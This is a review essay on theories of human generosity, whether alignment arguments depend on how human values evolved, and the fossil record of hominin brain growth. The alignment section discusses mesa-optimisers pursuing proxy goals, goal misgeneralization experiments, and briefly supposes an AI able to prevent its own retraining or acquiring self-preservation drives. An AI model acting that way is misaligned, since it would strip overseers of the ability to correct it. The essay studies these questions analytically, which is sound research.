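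Many researchers expect kin selection, reciprocity and costly signalling (showing off one's qualities by spending resources) to explain such generosity too, if some of it is an instinct misfiring in new surroundings. Qirko, in *The role of culture in evolutionary theories of human cooperation*, groups these researchers as neo-Darwinians. In the simplest version of this explanation, our ancestors lived in small bands and so rarely met anyone just once that they never evolved to treat one-off meetings differently. But recent foragers do meet outsiders, and some of the young men at the large Ju/'hoansi initiations presumably never met again.

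Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, proposed a version that does not require such meetings to be rare. A person who meets a stranger can only guess whether they will meet again. Being generous to someone who never returns wastes one small gift, whereas snubbing a future partner can lose years of cooperation. If snubbing a future partner is much worse, selection should favour people who are often generous to strangers they never meet again.

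Their simulation ran for 10,000 generations of 500 agents each. Each agent met one partner, either for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma or for a series of rounds, and received an imperfect clue about which it would be. Agents could either play tit for tat or always defect. At the start, they almost always defected when the evidence favoured a single round, but the probability of cooperating in that case could evolve.

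In a typical setting, half of the pairs met only once, and an agent that cooperated lost 1 unit and gave its partner 3. Agents that concluded they were in a one-shot meeting were wrong 16 per cent of the time. These agents evolved to cooperate 87 per cent of the time when repeated meetings lasted 5 rounds on average, and 96 per cent of the time when the average was 10. When better clues reduced the error rate to 7 per cent, they still cooperated 47 per cent of the time with an average of 10 rounds.

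The payoffs explain why. Against a tit-for-tat player, ten rounds of cooperation earn 10 × (3 − 1) = 20, while constant defection earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. With a 16 per cent chance that a meeting is repeated, cooperating with such a player gains an average of 0.16 × 17 = 2.72 from repeated meetings and loses 0.84 × 1 = 0.84 from one-off ones. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating loses 1. Across all partners, cooperating does better than defecting only if more than about 35 per cent of those in repeated meetings reciprocate. At the start of the simulation, about 84 per cent did.

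The strongest criticism concerns this assumption about partners. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, points out that the agents had only two strategies, although a repeated game allows infinitely many. Game theorists have shown that almost any pattern of behaviour can be stable if players punish those who depart from it. Tit for tat can also be displaced when a more forgiving strategy, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, spreads alongside one that defects on the first move. The second strategy then takes over. When Zefferman let other strategies compete, one-shot cooperation could almost disappear. He thinks ancestral groups settled into many patterns, some cooperative and some not, so individuals benefited from learning the local norms.

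Delton and Krasnow (2014) reply in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains* that two of Zefferman's four sets of simulations reproduced their result. In the other two, defecting on the first move was the best choice even in a long relationship, so an agent lost nothing by treating a future partner as a stranger. They also say that they assumed reciprocity existed and did not try to explain its origin. This is a fair answer, but it makes their conclusion conditional. Selection would have extended some cooperation to strangers if our ancestors already expected cooperation from most of the people they kept meeting.

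Zimmermann and Efferson add that agents in such models can't adjust their behaviour as they learn more about how long a relationship will last. Real people can often begin with a small favour and wait to see what happens, so a mistaken snub does less harm. *Super-additive cooperation* reports that neither repeated meetings nor competition between groups reliably supports cooperation on its own when people can choose how much to give, rather than only whether to give.

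The theories are not mutually exclusive, and several may help explain the same kind act. The act may also stem from an ability that evolved for something else, as it could if empathy began as a by-product of modelling other minds. The table lists what must have been true of the ancestral environment for each theory to hold.

| Account | Conditions it needs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatives living nearby, and ways to recognise them | Strong for care of family; weak for wider kindness, since most band members were probably not close kin |
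| Reciprocity | Long relationships, and help worth more than it costs | Conditions very likely; models also allow uncooperative outcomes |
| Partner choice | Freedom to change partners, and reliable reputations | Plausible from living foragers; does not explain anonymous gifts |
| Cooperative breeding | Mothers who needed help to raise children | Common among living foragers; starting date unknown and primate comparisons mixed |
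| Punishment and self-domestication | Coalitions that could safely kill or expel bullies | Ethnographers have recorded executions; past rates unknown |
| War between genetically distinct groups | Deadly wars, and enough genetic difference between neighbours | Bowles's values allow large sacrifices, Langergraber's only small ones |
| Cultural group selection | Lasting differences in norms, and competition that favours cooperative ones | Large differences between living groups; no measurements from the Pleistocene |
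| Misfiring of small-band instincts | Very few one-time meetings | Bands were often small, but recent foragers also met outsiders |
| Uncertainty about meeting again | Valuable long relationships, imperfect clues, and partners who reciprocate | Works in simulations that assume reciprocity; ancestral values unknown |

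## Do arguments about AI values depend on how human values evolved?

Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet few people try to leave as many descendants as they can. Writers on AI use this fact to support two claims. The weaker claim is that a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants something else. The stronger claim is that human kindness came from accidents of our ancestry, so AI training is unlikely to reproduce it, and only this claim depends on a theory of why people are kind.

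### Selecting for one thing and getting another

Much of the vocabulary for the weaker claim comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or designs for ones that score well on a goal it represents internally. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a neural network. If the resulting network also searches for plans, there are two optimisers, and their goals can differ. The base objective is the goal training uses to score networks, and the mesa-objective is the goal the network uses to choose plans.

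Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will score equally well. In a maze with a blue door and some red furniture, only the first will still go to the door.

Hubinger's team also uses evolution as an illustration. In a footnote, they call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and say they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Their main arguments are different. One is that pursuing a proxy for a goal takes less computation than pursuing the goal itself. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain does not need to. Training may favour proxies for the same reason, however human values evolved.

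The human evidence for the weaker claim also comes mostly from the present. In *A lot of people want kids*, another part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm banks pay donors rather than charge them. A donor can have 200 children with much less effort than it takes to raise two, but hardly any men try to do this.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with machinery that prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect most parents would eventually accept it, which would mean that parents love their children and not their genes. *Have we really forsaken natural selection* says that whether this would count as failure by evolution's standard is a matter of interpretation. It would if selection had been favouring genes made of DNA, but not if it had been favouring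 genes of any material. The sperm bank example avoids this ambiguity, since donors pass on ordinary DNA.

The weaker claim depends only on the facts that selection favoured reproduction and that people now mostly pursue other things. Neither fact would change if our ancestors had lived in forest instead of savannah, or if war had killed 2 per cent of them instead of 14.

### Was fitness ever the target?

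Critics of the weaker claim mostly accept both facts but dispute what follows for AI. Pope argues that selection could not have made people want fitness, because nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept, so nobody could want it more than others did. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier made the related argument that early humans could not infer the existence of DNA from anything they saw, so their genes would have had to specify the whole idea. Food and pain are much easier to specify because the senses detect them directly.

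An AI trained on human writing is in a different position, because that writing contains many concepts, such as kindness and honesty, that training could attach a goal to. Yudkowsky acknowledged part of Pope's point in an older essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he asks why selection gave people any motive besides fitness and notes that people have understood natural selection for less than two centuries.

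The obstacle was smaller than Pope suggests. Our ancestors knew nothing of genes, but they could surely think about having many grandchildren, and some probably wanted this more than others. Selection could have made that desire the main human motive, and it would have been a good proxy for fitness. This apparently didn't happen, perhaps because hunger, lust and affection achieved the same result with less planning.

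Kaj Sotala, who also writes on alignment, denies that fitness was a target of selection at all. When soot blackened some English cities, dark peppered moths were harder for birds to see and became more common. When the air cleared, light moths took over again. Sotala says that selection favoured a colour each time, and that fitness only measures how strongly it was favoured.

He illustrates this with an imaginary breeder who prefers light-coloured moths. In a population of 100, 36 moths have two copies of a gene variant for light colour, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder mates all the moths with two copies, three quarters of those with one and half of those with none. If each chosen moth passes on 100 gene copies, the light variant's share rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent. Each light copy has left 45 copies on average, and each dark copy 32.5. These averages are the fitnesses of the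 two variants, even though the breeder chose moths by their colour.

Sotala concludes that people have mostly kept the goals that selection produced, including sex, children and status. He argues that small families are not new, because foragers limited their numbers by infanticide long before modern contraception. AI developers can also reward the same thing throughout training, whereas natural environments keep changing, so an AI's values might be more stable than ours.

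The example of infanticide is weak. As one commenter objected, it is a poor substitute for contraception because the mother has already gone through a taxing and dangerous pregnancy. A stronger objection is that drives such as curiosity and the fear of death are not tied to any particular action, so the same drives can lead to entirely new behaviour when circumstances change. For example, people eradicated smallpox without acquiring a new drive to eradicate diseases.

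Sotala answers that people in the distant past would have understood this project and cheered it on. They probably would have, but this only shows that human goals make sense to other humans. Developers want to know whether an AI's goals will still suit the people who trained it. Sotala accepts that an AI's behaviour may drift from what training rewarded, but he denies that human history shows the drift will be catastrophic. He is right about this, because a single species cannot show how large such a drift usually is. His point about fitness applies equally to moths, so it doesn't depend on human history.

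Soares thinks it would not be reassuring if natural selection had no coherent target, because an AI might find human wishes just as incoherent and feel no more bound by them than people feel bound by selection.

### Does a large population count as success?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell accepts that evolution had a target and argues that humans hit it. He estimates that there are more than 10,000 times as many humans as expected for a typical great ape species. If growing intelligence tended to turn species away from reproduction, he would expect archaeologists to find the ruins of other intelligent species that had died out.

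His critics reply that selection favours genes that become more common than their rivals, even if the whole population shrinks. Suppose carriers of a gene always have 10 per cent more children than their neighbours, but everyone has 30 per cent fewer children once the whole population carries it. The gene will spread to everyone and may then drive the species to extinction. By this standard, a large human population does not prove success, and a man who doesn't donate to a sperm bank is passing up an enormous opportunity to spread his genes. Cannell answers that groups with many carriers lose out to other groups, so selection between groups works against such genes.

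The verdict also depends on the choice of measure. In *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, tailcalled points out that life on Earth arguably consists more of bacteria and trees than of people. Cannell gets his result by comparing humans with other apes.

The absence of ruins left by an earlier technological species is weak evidence, because we know of only one species that developed advanced technology. Cannell also admits that we could only find ourselves in a world where our own ancestors had survived. Finding the ruins of even one extinct civilisation of intelligent dinosaurs would badly damage his argument, though an ancient bottleneck in the human population would not affect it.

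### A guess about the origin of kindness

Soares made the stronger claim in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He and Yudkowsky explain it more fully in *Human Values Are Contingent*, which is also in the supplement to their book. They argue roughly as follows.

1. Our ancestors competed in groups, and they benefited from knowing who was a friend and who was about to betray them.
2. Other brains were hard to predict, but each ancestor had a similar brain to use as a template. Selection favoured an ability to think as if one were somebody else.
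3. The brain did not fully separate these imagined feelings from a person's own. Someone who saw a rock fall on another person's toe therefore winced.
4. This response grew into empathy. Friendship, romantic love and love of family also blurred together into a general goodwill.
5. Culture extended the goodwill to strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares think the Christian belief that God made everyone played a part in ending most slavery.
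6. An AI does not start with a humanlike brain. Training has to build its model of people from scratch, as a model of something unlike itself, so the AI's own responses have no reason to mix with the ones it predicts.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the story of the toe "one guess". They say the real history is probably more complicated and may go back long before primates.

Every step but the last is about history. If empathy began when early mammal mothers responded to the distress of their young, and tribal politics had nothing to do with it, the first two steps would be wrong, but an AI would still have no toes and no nerves that signal pain.

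Even if the evolutionary history is right, the conclusion about AI could be wrong. A language model learns by predicting human writing, and it generates its own answers with much the same machinery. How it represents people and how it behaves may therefore overlap more than Yudkowsky and Soares assume. The model could still predict that someone will wince without being moved by the pain. Researchers would have to study neural networks to find out, because evidence about human evolution can't settle the question.

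Human evolutionary history still matters to the stronger claim in one respect, because it supports the idea that kindness required an unlikely accident. If kindness can evolve in many ways, it matters less that an AI cannot develop it the way humans did.

Soares has other arguments that depend less on the details of our evolutionary past. Even if kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, a different mind could get the same benefit by building a reputation for honesty, making its thoughts easy for others to read or merging with its allies. Minds that adopt other people's goals can also differ in how far they adopt them, how patient they are and which kinds of cheating they notice. Small differences like these could produce something that people would not recognise as kindness.

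Soares's last argument, about reflection, does not depend on how human values evolved. In one example, an AI is kind only to people it can see through its camera, and then notices that this is inconsistent. It could become kind to everyone or drop kindness altogether. Soares concedes that each of his specific examples is implausible, but he uses them to show that small differences in how a mind resolves its conflicts can have large effects on its behaviour.

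### How often would kindness evolve?

One commenter objected to Soares's title because niceness occurs "often and reliably in nature", and suggested "Niceness is contingent" instead. Many animals do help relatives and regular partners, but the dispute is about goodwill towards strangers and weaker creatures, which is much rarer. Humans are not a reassuring example either, since, as another commenter noted, few people are vegan, and a powerful AI might treat people much as people treat animals.

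Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about beings unlike themselves. They imagine aliens who could calculate before they lived in large groups, so they measured kinship exactly and never developed a vaguer fellow feeling. They still think universal kindness is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI.

How rare kindness is among intelligent social species depends on which theory of its origin is right. Many might develop it if it arose in humans because people could choose their partners and learn about reputations, but far fewer would if it arose because mothers could not raise slow-growing children alone. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90 per cent of such species become kind to strangers if the first theory is right and 1 per cent if the second is. Someone who considers the theories equally likely should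 expect 45.5 per cent to become kind, the average of the two figures.

Human kindness does not help much in choosing between the theories, because humans meet the conditions under which each theory predicts kindness. Pope's point about our ignorance of the past therefore weakens the case that kindness is a fluke and, equally, the opposite case that intelligent social beings usually become kind.

Even a reliable figure for evolved species would not predict the values of an AI. The philosopher Brian Skyrms argues that cooperation arises partly because neighbours tend to behave alike, since they share genes or copy one another, so cooperators often meet other cooperators. This could happen in many species. But the commenter who cited Skyrms thought the explanation would not apply to a powerful AI, which would not have evolved alongside us and would have little reason to expect people to act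 as it does.

Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, is pessimistic without choosing between the theories. He argues that reciprocity, reputation and kin selection do not apply to advanced AI, partly because such a system would gain nothing by returning human favours. Almost no discovery about our ancestors would undermine this argument, but it assumes that the AI is already so capable that it doesn't need human cooperation.

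Hendrycks has also argued that natural selection among AI systems will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry and Friederich respond to this argument in *The Selfish Machine*, and Boudry compares AI development to dog breeding. Dogs evolved too, but people decided which dogs had puppies and mostly chose friendly ones. Companies likewise decide which AI models to release and retrain models that behave badly.

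Breeders, however, could put down a dangerous dog and try again. In the list MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky says he fears that developers will have to get alignment right on the first attempt that matters, though he does not claim it would be impossible with a century and unlimited retries. The comparison with dogs is therefore more convincing for present systems than for one that could prevent its own retraining.

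### Would the argument also condemn our descendants?

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases Yudkowsky and Soares as arguing that we can infer little about what a mind will want in new conditions from how selection or training shaped it, and that a powerful AI will therefore probably want things that lead it to kill us. Hanson objects that this argument proves too much. Selection and culture will change our descendants too, so by the same reasoning we should expect them to lose everything we value and to kill anyone weaker than themselves.

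Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it may change faster. He answered that culture also changes human values quickly, and that he sees no reason to care how much clock time the change takes. His objection counters any argument that relies only on the unpredictability of training, but not the claim that empathy depends on having a humanlike brain, since our descendants will presumably have one.

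Yudkowsky and Soares weaken that defence by attributing so much to culture. They say that nobody really knows whether a society can keep believing in the equal worth of all people for a century or two without a religion to support it. If they are right, our descendants could lose their kindness to strangers while keeping their human brains. Hanson suspects that the two consider culture minor compared with DNA, but they seem to give it a large role here.

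Hanson also doubts that a mind's later wants are impossible to predict from its training. In a comment on Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argues that people's liking for ice cream and sucralose was predictable, because any mind with limited resources needs quick ways to detect useful achievements, such as finding food. These detectors check only a few features, so a new object with the same features will trigger them. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, replies that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism this way. Both seem to be right. Lieder's reasoning gives developers grounds to expect misfires and some idea of where a few of the simple ones will occur, but it is little help in predicting more complicated ones. It also requires no details about the past except that sucralose was absent.

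### Could evolutionary psychology define human values?

If developers want an AI to share human values, they need to say what those values are. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. One contributor to the alignment debate considers this too vague and would instead use evolutionary psychology to define human values as the moral intuitions that nearly all people share because of evolution. By this standard, killing everyone is clearly wrong and fairness is clearly good, but the definition doesn't settle questions on which people disagree.

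A critic replied that evolved intuitions favour one's own tribe and include a desire for dominance, so copying them would not make an AI safe. The proposer agreed that copying all human behaviour would be dangerous, and wants an AI that serves human values but has no survival instinct of its own.

Researchers could identify shared intuitions by studying living people, so much of the proposal does not depend on the past. But it is also meant to explain when people are mistaken about what they value, and that part depends heavily on the history. For example, suppose someone donates to strangers overseas. If generosity evolved because our ancestors could never rule out meeting a stranger again, the donor is following a rule that selection favoured for dealing with strangers. If generosity is instead an instinct for small bands that misfires in the modern world, the donation looks like an error.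 An AI that wrongly accepted the second theory might try to talk people out of donating.

### Changing the training and looking again

Researchers can change how they train an AI and see what happens, which they can't do with human evolution. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right.

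The mouse did not learn to pursue the reward its designers intended, which supports the weaker claim. But it kept doing what training had reinforced, so anyone who had looked at the training mazes could have predicted the mistake. Researchers can also put the cheese in different places, train a new mouse and check whether it makes the same mistake. They can't run a similar experiment on human evolution, such as adding sperm banks to the Pleistocene to see whether people would evolve a desire to use them.

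*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* studied systems that learn from a fixed record of earlier behaviour. On many standard tests, they learned to perform well and safely even when the researchers had set every reward to zero or reversed its sign. The rewards were therefore a poor guide to what these systems would do, and the recorded behaviour mattered more. Developers have a record like this for an AI, but nobody has one for the human ancestors whose behaviour selection favoured.

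These systems are far simpler than a language model, and neither study tested kindness. A closer test would be to train copies of one language model on different accounts of how people treat each other, then compare how the copies treat someone who can do nothing for them in return.

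## When did human intelligence grow, and what exactly grew?

Fossils give only indirect evidence of when human ability rose, and they can't show whether it rose because individual brains improved or because shared knowledge did. Brains rot, but the space inside the skull is nearly the same size as the brain was, and researchers use its volume as a rough guide to what the brain could do.

Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give the volumes in the table below. Living chimpanzees average 405 ml.

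| Species | Approximate date (years ago) | Mean volume (ml) | Range (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 | – | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3 million | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | over 2 million to 1.5 million | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6 to 1.5 million | 825 | 750–900 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million to 110,000 | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
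| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 or earlier to 40,000 | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Pleistocene | 50,000 to 12,000 | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 | 512 | 465–560 | 2 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 | 426 | – | 1 |

Brains grew by only about a fifth in the first three million years or so, and then roughly tripled. By 300,000 years ago they were as large as ours. Two skulls of that age from Jebel Irhoud, in Morocco, have volumes of 1,375 and 1,467 ml. They are among the oldest skulls that researchers commonly class as *Homo sapiens*.

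The details are much less certain, because the evidence for the 900,000 years of *Australopithecus afarensis* comes from four skulls. Measurement also adds errors. One team put the volume of a skull from Ngawi, in Java, at 870 ml, based on the water displaced by a cast of its interior, and another got 959 ml from a digital scan.

### Steps or steady growth?

Tattersall and colleagues think that most of the growth came in jumps, when new species appeared. In Africa they see no consistent increase between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago, and then a jump with *Homo heidelbergensis*. This fits the theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which species mostly change quickly as they form and then change little for most of their existence.

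Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached the opposite conclusion from 285 skulls, that brains grew during the lifetime of each species rather than mainly when new species appeared. They split the age of each skull into two numbers, the average age of its species and the skull's distance from that average. After allowing for body mass and for how the species were related, they found that only the second number predicted brain size. If brains had grown mainly when new species appeared, the first number should have predicted it.

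They also counted how many times the family tree had branched on the way to each species. If brains had grown in jumps when new species formed, species with more branchings behind them should have larger brains, but the number of branchings did not predict brain size. Each new species seems to have started at about the relative brain size its parent species had reached.

The result depends on how the skulls are assigned to species. In Java, average braincase volume rises from 917 ml at Sangiran, the oldest of three sites, to 986 ml at Sambungmacan and 1,148 ml at Ngandong, the youngest. This is growth within a species if all these people were *Homo erectus*, but part of it is a difference between species if the Ngandong people were a separate species, as some researchers suspect.

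Püschel's team tried to allow for disputed classifications by running its analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, with disputed skulls assigned at random to one of the species proposed for them. It then tried other classifications and got much the same result. However, the classifications it describes in most detail merge species, while Tattersall and colleagues suspect that there were more species than anyone recognises. Body mass is another weak point, because the team had no estimate for 184 of the 285 individuals and drew values at random from what was known of their species.

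Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, avoided the species problem by treating 233 skulls as a single broad lineage. Averaged over periods of 100,000 years, they show four phases:

- little change from 3.2 to 2 million years ago;
- growth from 2 to 1.5 million years ago;
- little change from 1.5 million to 700,000 years ago;
- growth from 700,000 to 10,000 years ago.

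The pattern changes with the length of the periods. With periods of 50,000 years, Gingerich could no longer distinguish the two growth phases from random wandering. With periods of 200,000 years, the two quiet phases looked random instead. A straight line through all the skulls makes the whole history look like steady growth. He prefers periods of 100,000 years because the fossil dates are uncertain by about that much, but each period contains 4,000 generations, so a jump that took 200 generations would look the same as a rise that took 4,000.

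Püschel and colleagues have the better test of whether growth coincided with new species, and it counts against Tattersall's view, though it does not exclude short bursts within a species. The accounts largely agree on the last part of the record, so the dispute matters less there. Gingerich dates the start of a second growth phase to about 700,000 years ago, Tattersall places a leap in Africa about 600,000 years ago, and Püschel's team finds that brains grew faster within later species than within earlier ones. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019, *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*) also found that growth relative to body size accelerated. This fast phase still lasted about 28,000 generations.

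### How much selection did the growth need?

We can roughly estimate how strong selection on brain size had to be from how fast brain size increased. Gavrilets gives the usual summary that brain size in *Homo* tripled in 2.5 million years, or 100,000 generations at 25 years each.

Tripling adds ln 3 = 1.10 to the natural logarithm of volume. Among living people, according to Gingerich, the standard deviation of this logarithm is about 0.1, so the total change is 1.10/0.1 = 11 standard deviations. The average change per generation is

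R = 11/100,000 = 0.00011 standard deviations

If heritability was 0.5, the breeder's equation gives the average gap between the parents and the whole population:

S = R/h² = 0.00011/0.5 = 0.00022 standard deviations

For a brain of 1,000 ml, this gap is about 0.02 ml, less than a drop of water. Selection would have been strong enough if the person with the smallest brain in every 18,000 or so had no children and brain size made no difference to how many children everyone else had. In a population of 10,000, that is about one person every two generations.

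Could chance have done the same? The parents of each generation are a sample of the population, and by luck their genes may favour slightly larger or smaller brains than average. These small changes add up over time, a process called genetic drift. After t generations, the typical distance from the starting point, in standard deviations, is

√(h² × t/N<sub>e</sub>)

N<sub>e</sub>, the effective population size, is the number of breeding people in an idealised population that would undergo as much genetic drift as the real one. The result is √(0.5 × 100,000/10,000) = 2.2 for an N<sub>e</sub> of 10,000, and 7.1 for an N<sub>e</sub> of 1,000.

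Drift is as likely to shrink brains as to enlarge them. With an effective population size (N<sub>e</sub>) of 10,000, the chance that drift would increase brain size by 11 standard deviations is less than one in a million. With an N<sub>e</sub> of 1,000 it is about 6 per cent, so the arithmetic alone doesn't rule out drift, but the population would have had to stay that small for 2.5 million years. Tattersall and colleagues point out that brains also grew separately in Asian *Homo erectus*, in the Neanderthal line and in the African line that led to us. Drift gives no reason to expect growth in all three lineages.

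The calculation assumes that the growth was genetic, that our ancestors formed one population, and that heritability, the spread of brain sizes and the effective population size stayed constant. It also assumes that mutation replaced the genetic variation lost to selection and drift. Changing heritability to 0.3 or 0.8 changes S only to 0.00037 or 0.00014. Gingerich's own figures, 13.3 standard deviations in 127,600 generations, are close to those in the worked example.

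Selection could have been strong at times and still have averaged this low. At 0.16, the median strength that biologists have measured in other species, it could have tripled brain size in about 140 generations, or 3,500 years. Brief episodes of strong selection separated by long periods with none would give the same average as a weak, constant pressure. So would a large benefit almost offset by a large drawback. Gavrilets notes that the brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy, so larger brains certainly had drawbacks.

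Gingerich's data suggest that brain size fluctuated. He estimates, by extrapolating from longer intervals, that it typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, more than 1,000 times the long-run rate. Some of this must be noise, since he has only two or three skulls per date on average and individuals differ. If even a small part of it is real, most of the changes in brain size cancelled out.

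The calculation also does not identify the trait that selection favoured. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model in which brains reach human size without direct selection for brain size. They grow because the genes involved also affect follicles in the ovary, and selection acts on the follicles. The model shows only that large brains could have evolved as a by-product, but no measurement of skulls could rule this out.

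### Small brains, large Neanderthals and recent shrinkage

Some hominins survived without larger brains. *Homo naledi* lived in South Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, when other African hominins had brains nearly three times as large. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago and stood about a metre tall. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, it nevertheless made sophisticated tools and perhaps crossed water by boat. Gingerich excludes both species from his calculations as outliers, which is reasonable for a study of our own lineage. But his steady average therefore describes a lineage chosen after it was known to have ended in large brains.

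Ten late Neanderthals in one sample had an average brain volume of 1,567 ml, larger than that of late Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*. A larger brain therefore does not explain why our species spread across the world while the Neanderthals died out.

Human brains may have shrunk in the last few thousand years. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) used 987 skulls, from a fossil ape to recent people, and dated the start of a decrease to about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely on what others knew, so each person could manage with a smaller brain. They compared this with the division of labour among ants.

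Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that 578 of the skulls were from the last 100 years and only 23 from the critical period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, which adopted farming at different times. When Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the human skulls within each century, they found no significant change in the last 300,000 years or the last 30,000.

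DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) replied in *Human brains have shrunk* that this averaging gives one unusual skull from a thinly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. In their revised collection, brain size averaged 1,458 ml across 136 Pleistocene *Homo sapiens* and had since fallen by 117 or 159 ml, depending on the modern sample. They also listed 19 earlier studies that reported decreases averaging 8.5 per cent.

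The reply makes a good case that people now have smaller brains than people in the Pleistocene did. The evidence that the change began 3,000 years ago is much weaker, because comparing the two ends of a period can't show when a change began. De Caro (2024), in a commentary on the reply, sees little consensus on how brain size evolved. The reply also reports no trend within Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*, where Püschel and colleagues find growth. Püschel's team adjusted for body mass but found no link between brain size and body mass within species, so the adjustment probably doesn't explain the difference.

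A fall of 117 to 159 ml in brain volume is about one standard deviation. If it was genetic and took 3,000 years, or 120 generations, selection for smaller brains was about 75 times as strong as the average selection that had enlarged them. If the fall took 10,000 years, selection was still more than 20 times as strong. Some of the fall may not be genetic, since human bodies also became smaller in this period and poor diets can stunt growth. Brains apparently shrank in the same few thousand years in which people invented writing and built the first cities.

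### What the tools show

Stone tools provide separate evidence, and their history only partly matches that of brain volume. Tattersall and colleagues attribute the first tools, made more than about 2.8 million years ago, to one or more species of *Australopithecus* or their close relatives. Making them went beyond what living apes do, yet brains in that group did not grow afterwards. *Australopithecus garhi*, which may have butchered animals 2.5 million years ago, had a brain of 450 ml, almost exactly the average for the older *Australopithecus afarensis*.

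Handaxes appeared between 1.8 and 1.6 million years ago, during Gingerich's first growth phase, but toolmakers then changed them little for about a million years. New technology and brain growth match better in the time of *Homo heidelbergensis*, when throwing spears, built shelters and tools with handles first appeared, along with a clear increase in brain volume.

Tools with handles are also fairly good evidence of cumulative culture. A clever individual might discover alone that a broken stone has a sharp edge. But a stone-tipped spear combines a shaped point, a prepared shaft and a way to bind them, and each maker is unlikely to have invented all three. Handaxes are more ambiguous evidence. Their similarity over huge distances and timespans could mean that people copied each other carefully, or that there are only a few good ways to make a large cutting tool.

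In *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that the elements of modern behaviour, such as art, ornaments and rapidly changing tools, appeared in Africa at different times and places, much earlier than 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, when archaeologists once thought modern behaviour had suddenly begun. They argued that the change had looked sudden partly because archaeologists had focused on Europe, where *Homo sapiens* arrived late and brought these habits along.

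Tattersall and colleagues still favour a sudden change, but an earlier one. They think that people had modern anatomy, including a brain capable of symbolic thought, by 230,000 years ago, but began to think in symbols only about 100,000 years ago, when someone invented language. They add that symbolic thinking needs less brain tissue than the older kind, which would explain why brains later shrank.

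Toolmakers near Olorgesailie used pigments and distant obsidian about 320,000 years ago, which makes a single late change harder to accept. Pigment can have practical uses, so it doesn't prove symbolic thought. The absence of symbols from older sites is also weak evidence that their makers lacked symbolic thought, since speech, song and painted skin leave no trace. The gradual account fits the scattered African evidence better. Even a sudden change in behaviour would not require a change in the brain. Writing, for example, spread through populations whose brains had not changed to make it possible.

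### Was general intelligence the trait that grew?

If selection favoured general intelligence, people should surpass apes in every kind of thinking. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 by giving the same tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at tasks about the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden objects and comparing quantities, but much better at social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. Herrmann's team concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these skills develop first.

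The comparison has two weaknesses. The experimenters were human, which may have helped the children most in the tasks that involved watching or understanding another individual. The children also had years of brain growth ahead of them. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems too, and the experiment can't show how much of that later lead comes from teaching and how much from a brain that takes longer to mature.

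In a 2017 review, Judith Burkart and colleagues argued that general intelligence is not unique to humans, because in some species individuals that do well at one task also tend to do well at others. If they are right, human evolution expanded an ability that already existed.

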